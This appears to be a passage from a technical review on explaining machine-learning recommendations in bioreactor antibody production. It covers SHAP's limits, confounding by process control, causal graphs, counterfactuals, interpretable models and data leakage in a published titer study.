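The disguise failed when the classifier couldn't tell altered copies from real data, so making the copies more realistic is a natural defence. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022) gives an auditor a corrected explanation and a measure of how suspicious the model's behaviour is, and *SHLIME* (2025) proposes another repair. A simpler option for a plant is to change the readings only to values that occurred together in its past runs.

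### What a share cannot predict

Even when a model isn't designed to mislead and the shares are calculated exactly, an input's share doesn't show how the recommendation would change with that input. For example, two rules might depend only on lactate and both recommend no change at 1 g/L and a cut of 6 mL/h at 3 g/L. Under the first rule, the cut grows by 3 mL/h for each extra g/L. Under the second, it grows to 8 mL/h at 2 g/L and then shrinks by 2 mL/h for each extra g/L. If lactate is 1 g/L on a usual day and 3 g/L today, its share is −6 mL/h under both rules. If the next sample shows 3.5 g/L, the first rule will recommend a cut of 7.5 mL/h and the second a cut of 5 mL/h.

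Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general version of this. Their theorem covers methods that are complete, so that the shares add up to the whole change, and linear, so that in a model made of separate one-input terms each share depends only on its own term. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both. Suppose that someone uses an input's share to judge whether raising the input would raise the output. If the model may be any of a rich class, then

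specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the worst-case chance of detecting the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the worst-case chance of ruling it out when it is absent. A coin toss already reaches the bound. The proof uses the same idea as the two lactate rules. For any share and any behaviour near today's reading, some model has both, because a model can take whatever shape is needed between today's reading and the baseline.

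Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages, not just the worst case over all possible models. In a simple family of one-input polynomials, the sign of the share was wrong for at least a quarter of the models. They then trained ten neural networks on each of five tables of data and three sets of images, and tested whether explanation methods could tell which way to move a feature and whether the output was sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but not reliably.

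The theorem rules out treating a share as a forecast without knowing more about the model. It doesn't apply to linear models, and the shares are still a correct division of today's cut. Caraker and colleagues mistakenly cite it as proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, but SHAP has both.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly. To learn what happens if lactate rises, the software can run the model at 11 lactate values from 2.5 to 3.5 g/L and plot the result. They calculate that checking ten features together for sensitivity to a 5% change would take about 20,000 runs to guarantee catching over 90% of cases, provided that the output can't change too sharply. A small forest can complete these runs quickly, but MPC would again need hours.

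### A test before release

A plant could apply these checks together to recorded runs before operators see the display. They test only whether the explanation matches what the model computed, so an explanation can pass them all even if the model is wrong about the cells.

1. The process engineer writes down the questions that the display must answer, such as "which readings caused this cut?" or "will the cut deepen if lactate rises?", and sets the pass marks in advance.
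2. She replaces the model with a rule that uses lactate alone and keeps the plant's real readings. The display should give lactate the whole cut.
3. She trains a copy of the model on shuffled feed changes. The explanations should change substantially, including their signs.
4. On whole runs that the model has not seen, she replaces the top-ranked readings with values from comparable past runs, then repeats this in random order. She records the worst runs as well as the average.
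5. She adds noise equal to each sensor's measured error and counts how often the main reason changes.
6. She retrains the model at least five times, the minimum for the instability test that Caraker and colleagues propose, and lists the inputs that swap places.
7. She moves each displayed reading through its plausible range and checks that the recommendation responds as an operator would expect from the display.

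Nguyen and colleagues advise filing the model's accuracy, the deletion curve and the agreement between retrained models with any explanation that a maintenance engineer will read. They do not consider the chart a diagnosis if replacing a fifth of the readings barely changes the prediction.

The plant should not show operators explanations from a method that can't recover the lactate rule, or that gives the same reasons for a model trained on shuffled data. If the only failure is that lactate and osmolality swap places after retraining, the plant can keep the method and show the two as a single reason.

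## Does a faithful explanation tell the operator what to change?

Suppose the display in the running case has passed all these checks and shows "lactate −8, glucose −6". The operator could take the lactate bar to mean that the model used lactate, that lactate is harming the culture, or that lowering lactate now would help. The checks support only the first reading. Showing that lactate is harmful requires evidence from the cells. Even if it is harmful, the operator may have no way to lower it before the damage is done.

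Plant records make these claims easy to confuse because many readings change together as a culture ages, and controllers and operators react to those readings.

### Titer models trained on AstraZeneca's records

Kubra and Shaik (2026), in *Data-Driven Approach for Bioreactor Monitoring and Prediction in Monoclonal Antibody Production*, used records of 106 CHO cultures that AstraZeneca ran between 2010 and 2016. They trained models to estimate titer from the other readings taken at the same time, then explained the two best models. One was a gradient boosting model, which adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The other combined three tree-based models.

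Besides SHAP, they used permutation importance, which shuffles one input among the test samples and records how far the model's accuracy falls. They also used partial dependence, which sets one input to the same value a in all m samples, leaves the other inputs as recorded, and averages the predictions:

PD(a) = (1/m) × Σᵢ f(a, other inputs of sample i)

Shuffling elapsed culture time reduced both models' accuracy far more than shuffling any other input. It lowered R², the share of the variation in titer that a model explains, by about 0.75 in the gradient boosting model, from an initial 0.98, and by about 0.42 in the combined model.

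The high score for elapsed time is believable, since antibody builds up in the vessel over time. But titer stalled from day 11 in three of the Boehringer Ingelheim vessels, and an operator might wrongly conclude from the score that a longer run always gives more product. Elapsed time is also a proxy for everything else that changes as the culture ages, so its score doesn't show which of those changes matters.

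The methods often gave different impressions of the same reading:

| Reading | Correlation with titer | SHAP | Partial dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | +0.92 | Largest by far | Prediction rises throughout |
| Osmolality | +0.60 | Moderate; high values lower the prediction | Prediction rises |
| Potassium | +0.57 | Small | Prediction rises |
| Ammonia | +0.45 | Small | Prediction falls steeply |
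| Glucose | Weak | Near zero | Prediction highest at low glucose |

Ammonia is a waste product that can slow growth, so its positive correlation looks odd. Kubra and Shaik suggest that ammonia and titer both accumulate with time. An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose that ammonia A rises by 0.5 mM a day and that titer Y, in mg/L, depends on the day t and on ammonia:

Y = 250t − 100A

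During a run, ammonia rises with time as A = 0.5t, so titer is Y = 200t = 400A. In the records, each extra 1 mM of ammonia goes with 400 mg/L more titer, but adding 1 mM to the vessel would lower titer by 100 mg/L.

The partial dependence curve for ammonia slopes in the direction a biologist would expect, with the prediction dropping sharply above 0.2 to 0.3 mM. But it would also be a mistake for an operator to treat 0.3 mM as an upper limit. To draw the curve, the software set ammonia to zero even in two-week-old cultures, a combination that probably never occurs. The concentrations are also uncertain, because AstraZeneca released scaled data to protect confidential information and Kubra and Shaik converted them back using ranges from other publications. As a result, 0.3 mM may not match any concentration in the original vessels.

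Osmolality is harder to interpret because an operator following the SHAP plot would lower it, while one following the partial dependence curve would raise it. Kubra and Shaik cite cell biology to support both directions, since high osmolality can inhibit growth and a mild increase can raise the output per cell. Both effects may be real, but agreement with the literature is a weak test of the explanation if the literature can support either direction.

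They themselves warn against interpreting potassium as a cause of high titer. They suggest that potassium rises late in the run, when many cells are dying and titer is already high. If so, an operator who added potassium would be reproducing an effect of a long run rather than a cause of high titer.

Glutamine had the second-highest SHAP score or close to it, and higher glutamine readings went with higher predicted titer. But glutamine was missing from 34% of the records, more than any other reading, and another model filled the gaps using the other readings and the culture's age. Some of glutamine's apparent importance may therefore come from that model. *Flux Sampling Suggests Metabolic Signatures of High Antibody‐Producing CHO Cells* similarly leaves open whether changes in how cells consume amino acids drive antibody production or follow from it. It calls for experiments with specially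 designed media to find out.

### How control hides a cause

Glucose and pH scored near zero, although cells depend on both. Kubra and Shaik explain that AstraZeneca had kept them within narrow ranges, so they varied too little to account for differences in titer. An operator who used the scores to set priorities might ignore a drifting pH probe.

Suppose each extra degree of temperature lowers titer by 200 mg/L, and all other causes together give titer a standard deviation of 200 mg/L. If temperature varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 °C, it accounts for 200² ÷ (200² + 200²), or 50%, of the variance in titer. If a controller reduces that standard deviation to 0.1 °C, temperature accounts for only 20² ÷ (20² + 200²), or 1%. An extra degree would still lower titer by 200 mg/L, but the records contain almost no examples of it.

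The missing variation shows up in the equipment that makes the corrections. *A Synthetic Benchmark for Target-Centric Causal Discovery in Industrial Processes* (Ziletti, 2026) describes a loop that holds a vessel's temperature steady by moving a coolant valve. The tighter the loop, the less the temperature varies and the more the valve position varies. Suppose that a dense culture gives off more heat and also makes more antibody. A titer model could learn that an open coolant valve predicts high titer, and SHAP would faithfully show that the model uses the valve position, even though opening the valve by hand would only cool the cells.

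People create the same problem when they follow a rule. *Use and Abuse of Regression* (Box, 1966) describes a hypothetical chemical plant where operators raise the pressure whenever the mixture froths. An unsuspected impurity causes the frothing and also lowers the yield. The records therefore show low yield at high pressure, even if pressure has no effect on yield. This pattern is good enough for predicting yield as long as operators keep to their rule, but it fails when someone lowers the pressure to raise the yield.

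If operators at a bioreactor plant cut the feed whenever lactate is high, the cultures that get the least feed will include many that were already in trouble. A titer model trained on those records may learn that more feed means more product. Software that searched this model for the best feed rate would recommend overfeeding the weakest cultures, and a faithful explanation would give the low feed rate as the reason for the low predicted titer.

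### Changing the settings on purpose

In a designed experiment, the experimenter fixes the settings in advance, so they can't be a reaction to the state of the culture. Similarly, according to the review *Improving recombinant protein productivity in CHO cells via multi-omics data integration*, experiments that switch genes off can test whether those genes affect productivity, which correlations alone can't establish.

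Gangwar, Balraj and Rathore (2024), in *Explainable AI for CHO cell culture media optimization*, combined a designed experiment with SHAP and then tested the result. They used CHO cells to make trastuzumab, the antibody sold as Herceptin, and wanted to match Herceptin's charge variants, which are versions of the antibody that differ slightly in electrical charge. They grew the cells in 34 media with different amounts of seven metals and trained random forests on the results. Iron had the highest SHAP score for acidic variants, and zinc for basic ones.

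The team then ran 42 more cultures that varied only iron and zinc, trained a gradient boosting model, and used it to screen about 625 simulated recipes. They chose 20 ppm of iron and 5.5 ppm of zinc and tested this recipe in duplicate flasks:

| Charge variants | Original medium | Chosen recipe | Herceptin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acidic | 17.64% | 25.1% | 24.97% |
| Basic | 12.86% | 13.5% | 11.41% |

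The acidic variants almost exactly matched the target, which is good evidence that the recipe works for them. The basic variants moved slightly in the wrong direction. Gangwar and colleagues report no significant difference from Herceptin, but a comparison with two flasks could easily miss a gap of two percentage points. In the screening cultures, more iron was associated with more basic variants, so the added iron may have cancelled the benefit of the zinc. The final test changed both metals at once, so it can't show whether this happened. Titer also fell by about 7%, which a model of charge variants could not have predicted.

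The experiment tested the recipe more than SHAP, because earlier studies had already linked iron, copper and zinc to charge variants, and the team did not run a recipe built on low-ranked metals for comparison. But the ranking was much easier to interpret than one from plant records, because the team had set the metal concentrations itself.

An experiment can also restore variation that control has removed. *Machine Learning‐Powered Optimization of a CHO Cell Cultivation Process* describes four cultures run at deliberately extreme settings, with pH at 7.3 to 7.4 instead of 7.1 to 7.2, dissolved oxygen at 90% instead of 60%, and 1 or 2 mM of starting glutamine instead of 6. The experimenters expected less antibody. All four cultures had fewer cells at their peak than the standard ones, but their titers were between 3.05 and 3.56 g/L, compared with 3.02 g/L under standard conditions. This would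 have surprised anyone who had learned from the AstraZeneca records that glutamine raises titer and pH hardly matters. But the four runs changed pH, oxygen and glutamine together, so they don't show which change helped. To find out, the experimenters would need to run the other combinations, such as high pH with normal oxygen.

### Causal graphs

A plant can't run an experiment for every question, so engineers also try to infer causes from existing records. A causal graph, which has an arrow from each cause to its effects, helps them decide which readings to hold constant in a comparison. In the ammonia example, time has arrows to both ammonia and titer, so a fair comparison uses cultures of the same age. Holding more readings constant can make a comparison worse. If extra feed harms the cells by raising lactate, comparing only cultures with equal lactate would hide the harm.

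Xie, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable Biomanufacturing Process Risk and Sensitivity Analyses for Quality-by-Design and Stability Control*, drew the arrows from knowledge of the process and estimated their strengths from data. Their model is a Bayesian network, in which each quantity depends on its direct causes plus a random remainder:

Xₖ = μₖ + Σⱼ βⱼₖ (Xⱼ − μⱼ) + eₖ

Here μₖ is the average of quantity k, βⱼₖ is how much that quantity changes for each unit of cause j, and eₖ covers everything the graph leaves out. The method then uses Shapley values to divide the variance of the final product among the inputs. When the inputs are independent, each input's share is its variance times the square of its total effect on the product. The method computes that effect by multiplying the β values along each path from the input to the product and adding the results.

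Suppose each extra 1 mL/h of feed adds 0.5 million cells per mL, and each million cells per mL adds 100 mg/L of titer. The total effect of feed on titer is then 50 mg/L per mL/h. If the feed rate has a standard deviation of 2 mL/h between batches, it contributes 50² × 2² = 10,000 to the variance in titer. Tighter control that cut the standard deviation to 0.2 mL/h would reduce this contribution to 100, but the effect would not change. An engineer investigating why batches differ needs the contribution to variance, while an operator considering a change needs the effect. SHAP scores from an ordinary titer model don't reliably give either quantity.

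Xie and colleagues first tested the method on 30 simulated batches of an antibody process. Dissolved oxygen in the culture accounted for 59.6% of the variance in final protein content, and the method's average estimate was 55.1%. Its typical error was 7.9 percentage points, compared with 11.1 for an older method based on regression. But the simulator used the same graph as the analysis, so the test doesn't show what happens when an engineer draws an arrow wrongly.

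They also applied it to eight real fed-batch cultures of a yeast that makes citric acid, using a graph with 62 quantities. They attributed the largest share of the variance in final citric acid, 14%, to the oil left in the vessel at 28 hours, with an uncertainty of 16 percentage points. Eight batches are too few for such a large graph. A result for yeast growth shows why the arrows matter. Leftover oil at 102 hours seemed to affect the final amount of yeast, but the team explains that oil droplets scatter light and so distort the optical measurement of cells. An operator who removed the oil might improve the reading without changing the yeast.

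Other methods try to learn the arrows from the data. Ziletti tested eight methods on 1,190 simulated batch plants, each with a known set of direct causes for one target, such as quality or yield. One of the better methods, PCMCI+, checks whether a reading still carries information about the target once the other readings are known. It ranked a true direct cause first in 78% of plants, compared with 64% for simple correlation and 13% for a random guess. In plants that combined a weak signal with hidden common causes and other difficulties, the rates fell to 41% for PCMCI+ and 16% for correlation.

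Adding a controller barely worsened the results of PCMCI+ and two other methods that adjust for the remaining readings. But the benchmark leaves the controller's valve and the disturbance the controller corrects off the list of possible causes, which rules out some wrong answers the methods might otherwise have chosen. PCMCI+ did worse with 25 batches than with 200, and many antibody plants have closer to 25. At best, a learned graph suggests which experiment to run next. *Advanced analysis of formulation parameters governing encapsulation efficiency*, a study of drug carriers, describes its graph as one explanation consistent with the data, not a verified structure.

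### Mechanistic equations

Some effects follow from physics and don't have to be learned from records. Suppose the vessel in the running case holds 20 litres and the feed contains 100 g/L of glucose. Cutting the feed by 14 mL/h for a day withholds 336 mL of feed, or 33.6 g of glucose. If the cells keep consuming glucose at the same rate, its concentration tomorrow will be about 1.7 g/L lower than without the cut, even if no one at the plant has ever made such a cut. But the equations need data to predict how the cells will respond to less glucose, because that depends on biology.

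Recent work fills gaps in the biology by choosing among possible mechanisms. Choy, Xie and Wang (2025), in *A Symbolic and Statistical Learning Framework to Discover Bioprocessing Regulatory Mechanism*, start from equations for a cell culture and a list of ways in which one substance might regulate another. Their software estimates which of these mechanisms are active, how strong they are, and how uncertain those estimates are. They report that it recovered missing mechanisms from limited data, but it can find only those a biologist has listed. *RAPTOR-GEN* (2025) describes a faster way to fit such equations to sparse data of different kinds, from measurements on single cells to nutrient concentrations in the vessel. Hybrid models, which combine such equations with learned parts, can also support claims about an action's effects if the learned parts don't simply copy the operating habits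 in the plant's records.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ for the model's output to be different. To find one, the software looks for the readings x′ that are closest to today's readings x and give a chosen output y′:

minimise distance(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′

In the running case, if glucose had been 4 g/L instead of 6, with lactate still at 3 g/L, the feed rule would have cut the feed by 6 mL/h instead of 14, leaving it at 34 mL/h instead of 26. This statement is faithful to the model because the software gets it by running the model on the changed readings. It also avoids the mistake of treating a SHAP share as a forecast.

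There is usually more than one answer. Lactate at 1.4 g/L, with glucose still at 6, would also have given 34 mL/h. Which of the two changes is smaller depends on how the software measures distance. In g/L, the lactate change is smaller, at 1.6 against 2 for glucose. But if glucose usually varies by 1 g/L between runs and lactate by 0.5, the glucose change is smaller, at 2 typical deviations against 3.2 for lactate. Someone has to choose the distance measure, as with the baseline for Shapley values.

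The operator can't act on either version as it stands. No control on the reactor sets glucose to 4 g/L while keeping lactate at 3 g/L. She would have to cut the feed and wait for the cells to use up the surplus. At 26 mL/h, that would take more than a day if glucose would otherwise have stayed at 6 g/L. Lactate will also have changed by then. The rule will give 32.8 mL/h if lactate has risen to 3.4 g/L, or 37 mL/h if the cells have started to consume it and it has dropped to 2 g/L. The counterfactual is also circular as advice, because she would have to lower glucose by making the cut the system had already recommended.

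A titer model might give the counterfactual "Titer would have been higher with more potassium." This may describe the model correctly but be useless to the plant, because potassium probably doesn't raise titer. A claim about the culture itself needs a causal basis, such as an experiment, a well-tested causal graph or a mass balance.

An operator can use a counterfactual if she has a control that produces the change, the explanation includes everything else that control will affect, there is still time to act, and the change stays within validated ranges. It is therefore better to describe alternative actions than alternative readings. MPC can do this by solving its problem again with the operator's feed rate, while a model that only predicts titer also needs a causal model of the culture.

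Many correct explanations identify a change that the operator can no longer make. For the late lactate buildup at Boehringer Ingelheim, "lower the oxygen on day 3" could help the process engineer plan the next run, but the operator cannot act on it on day 11.

Validated ranges are the settings within which the plant has shown that the process makes acceptable product. A search for the best predicted titer can pick settings outside them unless someone builds them in as limits. The model is also likely to be least reliable outside them, because its training data includes few runs there. Gangwar and colleagues could put 20 ppm of iron in a development flask, but an operator making a licensed medicine couldn't add it to a batch just because a chart ranked iron first.

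If 34 mL/h were within the validated range, software that applied these conditions could show the operator in the running case that choosing 34 mL/h instead of 26 would leave glucose about 1 g/L higher tomorrow, provided the cells keep consuming it at the same rate. It would not show her "glucose at 4 g/L". She could check the predicted difference against the next sample.

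## Must a plant give up accuracy to get a readable model?

An operator can read the calculation behind an interpretable model's recommendation, so nobody has to check a separate explanation against it. The usual objection is that a model simple enough to read will predict a living culture badly. On AstraZeneca's antibody records, readable models did much worse than large tree ensembles at predicting final titer. But the test's design probably raised the ensembles' scores, and the test left out some of the best readable models.

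### Rudin's argument and the objection from biology

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that a model must give up accuracy to be interpretable. Her claim mainly concerns structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of named measurements. On such data, she writes, neural networks and random forests often do no better than much simpler models. For example, COMPAS, American software that predicts whether a person will be arrested again, uses more than 130 factors. Three rules based on age, sex and past offences were about as accurate on data from one Florida county. In a project on electrical failures in New York, algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained more from correcting data problems that it found by interpreting its models.

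Rudin also argues that people can't easily combine a black box's output with what they know from other sources. For example, an operator may know that someone replaced the lactate probe this morning. If she can read the feed rule, she can work out how much of a recommended feed cut depends on the lactate reading and discount that part.

None of Rudin's examples is a bioreactor, and cells rarely respond linearly to their conditions. Raising the temperature speeds growth until an optimum and then slows it, but a linear model has to give temperature the same slope throughout. The effects of variables also depend on each other, as those of glucose and lactate do in the feed rule. Kubra and Shaik say linear models did badly on the AstraZeneca data because of this nonlinearity.

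Rudin (2025) would accept much of that. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, she describes linear models as too simple for most problems and defends flexible models that still fit on a sheet of paper. She limits the claim to noisy problems, in which the same inputs can lead to different outcomes. Complex networks dominate tasks without that noise, such as recognizing a chair in a photograph.

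Whether a simple model is accurate enough depends partly on how noisy the problem is, but it also helps if the physics is nearly linear. Predicting final titer from the first week is noisy because much can still happen to the culture. Estimating glucose from a Raman spectrum is much less noisy, yet a linear model with five combined variables came close to laboratory accuracy at AstraZeneca.

### Many good models, few runs

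Rudin's explanation for the small gap is that many different models can fit the same data about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which, as *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) recounts, four characters describe the same crime in entirely different ways. The Rashomon set contains every model f whose error is within a chosen margin ε of the best:

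error(f) ≤ error(best) + ε

Suppose a wavy curve predicts titer well. Slightly smoothing the curve changes its predictions only a little, so the smoother curve may also belong to the set of models that predict about equally well. The larger this set is, the more likely it is to include a curve simple enough to read.

Noise tends to enlarge the set of models that score about the same. When outcomes are noisy, complex models do worse on new data, so analysts restrict themselves to simpler ones, and a larger share of those fall in the set. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses this mechanism to explain why simple models often match black boxes on noisy tabular data.

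Small datasets also make it hard to tell which model is more accurate. Gerstweiler and Zhang (2025) write in *How 'Explainable ML' Can Improve Process Performance* that bioprocess engineers typically have a few dozen or a few hundred runs. Suppose a plant holds out 20 runs to test whether a model can predict which runs will reach their target titer. Each run accounts for 5 percentage points of the measured accuracy. If the model's true accuracy is 90%, the measured accuracy will have a standard error of about 7 points, compared with about 2 points on 200 runs. The plant therefore has little reason to prefer a complex model that gets one more run right. But it also can't conclude that the simple model is as good, because a test on 20 runs could easily miss a real gap of 10 points.

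*Can we Agree?* (2023) points out that models with equal scores can use different inputs. This is a problem for anyone who wants to learn biology from a single model, but it also lets a plant choose the model that depends on its most reliable sensors.

Rudin suggests that when very different algorithms, such as random forests, neural networks and support vector machines, perform similarly on the same data, it is a sign that the Rashomon set is large.

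### Predicting final titer from the first week

Kubra and Shaik tried 34 models on two tasks. One was to estimate today's titer from today's readings. The other was to predict titer at harvest from readings on days 1 to 7, which would give a plant time to act. These are some of the results for the early prediction:

| Model | Test R² | Cross-validated R² | Test error (RMSE, mg/L) |
|---|---|---|---|
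| Four linear models | 0.63–0.70 | 0.63–0.67 | 710–787 |
| One decision tree | 0.752 | 0.857 | 643 |
| Small neural network | 0.825 | 0.842 | 540 |
| Support vector machine | 0.855 | 0.840 | 491 |
| Random forest | 0.913 | 0.930 | 382 |
| LightGBM | 0.930 | 0.933 | 342 |
| Best stacked ensemble | 0.934 | 0.936 | 333 |

LightGBM is a fast form of gradient boosting. The stacked ensemble feeds the predictions of three tree-based models into a linear regression. If the results are taken at face value, choosing the best linear model over the best ensemble would double the typical error.

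Stacking added almost no accuracy, since XGBoost, one of the three models in the stack, had the same cross-validated R² on its own. A plant could therefore use XGBoost alone, though a single boosted ensemble is still unreadable.

The single decision tree was more accurate than its R² suggests. Its average percentage error was 9.8%, against 8.2% for LightGBM, but its RMSE was nearly twice LightGBM's. RMSE gives extra weight to large errors, so the tree was probably close for most of the test data and badly wrong for a few points. An engineer would want to know which cultures those points came from. The tree also may not have been readable, since it explained 94% of the variation in its training data, which suggests it had a lot of branches.

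The random forest, the support vector machine and the neural network scored quite differently, so by Rudin's sign the Rashomon set looks small here. For today's titer, the best linear model reached 0.888 and the best ensemble 0.980, a gap of 0.09. For final titer the gap was 0.24, even though that task is noisier and, in theory, should have a smaller gap. Elapsed time may explain some of this difference, since it predicts today's titer well and a linear model can use it. The rest could come from the biology or from how Kubra and Shaik divided the data.

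### Cultures on both sides of the split

Kubra and Shaik randomly assigned 80% of the data to the training set and 20% to the test set. They don't describe any step to keep all the data from a culture in the same set. This matters more if each row is one day of a culture than if it is a whole culture, but the paper doesn't state which it is.

The linear results suggest that each row held a single day of readings. If each row had held a week of readings, there would have been over 100 inputs for about 78 training cultures. Ordinary linear regression can fit such data perfectly, but here its R² was only 0.714 on its own training set. The team might instead have averaged each week into one row, in which case the problem below would not arise.

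If the rows are days, each culture contributes up to seven, all with the same final titer as the target. For a test row from a culture with seven rows, the chance that the other six all landed in the test set is 0.2⁶, or about 1 in 16,000. Nearly every test row would therefore have the same titer as a training row from the same culture. A tree ensemble can identify a culture from readings that change slowly, such as cell size, and return the titer it stored for that culture. A linear model with about 20 coefficients can't store the titers of 98 cultures. Kubra and Shaik also converted each culture's name into a number that a model could use as an input, but they don't say whether the final models used it.

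*Cell-level random splits leak group-owned answers in single-cell benchmarks* describes the same mechanism in genomics and compares it to an open-book exam. In *Leakage-Free Benchmarking of Electronic Noses for Beef Freshness*, a network scored 0.97 out of 1 with a random split and 0.50 when the test held out whole groups of samples, with nothing else changed. The yeast study's error shrank about tenfold for a similar reason. These figures can't be carried over to antibody titer, but they show that a random split can produce gaps well above 0.24.

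### Filled-in answers

The second weakness is that Kubra and Shaik filled in missing titers before they split the data. Titer was missing from 29% of the records, and they used LightGBM to estimate it from the other readings. Some of the "true" titers in the test set are therefore LightGBM estimates, which another tree ensemble will probably reproduce more easily than laboratory measurements.

Suppose an ensemble has an R² of 0.90 on measured titers and 0.99 on filled ones, and the two groups vary equally. With 29% filled, its overall score is

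0.71 × 0.90 + 0.29 × 0.99 = 0.93

A linear model would gain less because it can't fit the bends and jumps in LightGBM's estimates. The effect on early prediction depends on how many harvest titers were missing, which Kubra and Shaik don't report.

Filling in missing inputs can also leak the answer. The team estimated each missing reading from all the other variables, apparently including titer, so a filled-in glutamine value, for example, may contain information about the titer the model has to predict. In the beef study, an extreme case, freshness grades came from a bacterial count, and giving a random forest that count as an input raised its accuracy from 0.777 to 0.9985.

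Kubra and Shaik had good reason to fill in missing inputs, because only 138 records, from 38 of the 106 cultures, had a measured titer and no missing values. But they could have done so and still tested only on measured titers.

Both weaknesses favour tree ensembles, so the true gap is probably smaller than 0.24. It may still be large, because the linear models couldn't represent an optimum or an interaction under any split.

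### Holding out whole cultures

A fairer test would split the 98 cultures that remained after Kubra and Shaik removed eight unusual ones into five groups of about 20. For each group in turn, an engineer would fit the gap-filling model and the titer models on the other four groups, fill gaps in the held-out group's inputs without using titer, and score the predictions only against measured harvest titers. *Age-Associated Plasma Protein Signatures and Proteomic Age Estimation*, a study of blood proteins, likewise filled gaps only within the training part of each split.

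*Real‐Time Biomass Estimation in High‐Density Yeast Fermentations Using Soft Sensor Modeling* shows that holding out complete batches is practical even with very few runs. It held out one batch at a time from the five to seven available for each yeast. Each time, it also recalculated a threshold used to prepare the optical readings, so that the held-out batch could not influence the threshold.

Which group to hold out depends on what the plant wants to predict. *Artificial intelligence–assisted smart hydrogel bioinks in 3D bioprinting* recommends matching the group to the level at which the model must generalise. Holding out cultures tests how well the model predicts the next run of a familiar process. AstraZeneca's records cover several antibodies, so holding out every culture of one antibody would test how well the model predicts the next product.

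The comparison should also include stronger readable models. Kubra and Shaik's 34 models did not include an additive model or partial least squares, the industry's standard method.

### Partial least squares, additive models and small trees

Partial least squares (PLS) is the linear method behind many soft sensors. Its orthogonal version (OPLS) first separates out variation unrelated to the target, which makes the remaining weights easier to interpret. Neither method can represent an optimum unless an engineer adds a curved input.

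How much accuracy a plant loses by using PLS depends on what it is predicting. Kubra and Shaik summarise a study by Liang and colleagues that compared OPLS, a neural network and a set of equations for cell metabolism. The equations predicted growth and antibody production best, but OPLS was more effective for the sugars attached to the antibody. Kubra and Shaik also describe work by Narayanan and colleagues in which a decision tree sorted cultures into groups, each with its own PLS model. This predicted product quality better than more traditional methods, and an engineer could still read each branch and its weights.

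An additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results:

prediction = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_n(x_n)

An engineer can print an additive model's curves and read a prediction off them with a ruler. One way to fit such a model is gradient boosting in which each small tree uses only one input. In the running case, an additive model could reproduce the terms −2(G − 4) and −3(L − 1) but not the interaction between glucose and lactate, so it might recommend a cut of 10 mL/h instead of 14. Adding one joint term for the two, shown as a coloured grid, would restore the other 4 mL/h.

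Rudin reports that an additive model was as accurate as the black-box models in a 2018 credit-scoring competition. The organisers had asked for a black box with an explanation. Comparable tests on bioreactor data are hard to find, although the method suits a table of 20 named readings.

Decision trees also have more potential than the 0.752 implies. CART, the usual algorithm from 1984, chooses one split at a time and never reconsiders the whole tree. Newer algorithms search for the tree that minimises

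error + λ × number of leaves

When λ is 0.01, the tree gains a leaf only if that reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. Rudin argues that people have wrongly judged all decision trees by CART's results. Kubra and Shaik don't name their tree algorithm, but they used the scikit-learn software, whose standard tree is a version of CART.

### Symbolic regression

Symbolic regression searches for a formula by combining variables and operations such as addition and division into candidates, keeping those that fit the data well, and altering or recombining them over many rounds. Riezzo, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *A Data-Efficient Symbolic Regression Framework for Automated Interpretable Bioprocess Modelling*, tried this on three simulated runs with a yeast that makes the pigment astaxanthin.

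They started from the Monod equation, in which growth on a sugar S levels off as the sugar becomes plentiful:

growth rate = μS / (K + S)

The simulator used a more complicated rule. Growth on sucrose S₁ also slowed when cells X were dense and when glucose S₂ was present:

growth rate = μS₁ / [(S₁ + KX)(1 + kS₂)]

The software had to find the missing parts for both sugars. The first approach inserted each candidate formula into the full model and compared the predicted concentrations with the data. The average error was 8.9%, but the formulas were wrong. Concentrations accumulate over time, so different growth rates can produce nearly the same curve. The second approach estimated how the growth terms changed over time, then searched for formulas that matched those estimates. This cut the error to 3.5% and recovered the true formulas, although the harder one needed further rounds of holding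 some terms fixed while varying others.

An operator could have easily read the first set of formulas and learned false biology from them. Symbolic regression is also subject to the Rashomon effect, in which different models fit the same data about equally well, so a good fit on three runs is weak evidence for any one formula. Riezzo and colleagues chose among candidate formulas using a score that penalises extra constants more heavily when data are scarce. In the score's standard form, the penalty for five constants is 25 with 10 data points and about 11 with 100.

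The study did not run a neural network on the same data, so it gives no figure for the accuracy lost. Riezzo and colleagues acknowledge that they have not validated the method on noisy data, a serious gap for anyone who works with real cultures.

### What stays unreadable in a hybrid model

A hybrid model uses equations where the biology is known well enough and learns the rest from data. *Hybrid modeling for in silico optimization of a dynamic perfusion cell culture* (Agarwal, McCready and colleagues, 2024) describes one built for CHO cells in perfusion, where fresh medium flows in and used medium flows out while a filter keeps the cells in. Three of the paper's seven authors worked for Sartorius, which makes the bioreactors.

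Equations track living, dead and burst cells. They also track Φ, a catch-all for waste that slows growth:

growth rate = μ_max × 1 / [(Φ/K)³ + 1] × effects of temperature and pH

An engineer can see directly from this that growth halves when Φ reaches K and drops to a ninth when Φ reaches twice K. The model calculates Φ from the number of living cells and the flow of medium, assuming that each cell makes waste at a constant rate. The operator can follow the arithmetic but can't check the result against a sample, because no instrument measured Φ.

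Agarwal and colleagues used a neural network with two hidden layers, of 16 and 10 units, to estimate antibody production per cell. The network has six inputs and about 290 adjustable weights, and they trained it on three runs. This part of the model is unreadable. They applied SHAP to it and found that feed rate and burst cells mattered most, so the questions about post hoc explanations also apply to estimates of how much antibody, the plant's product, each cell makes.

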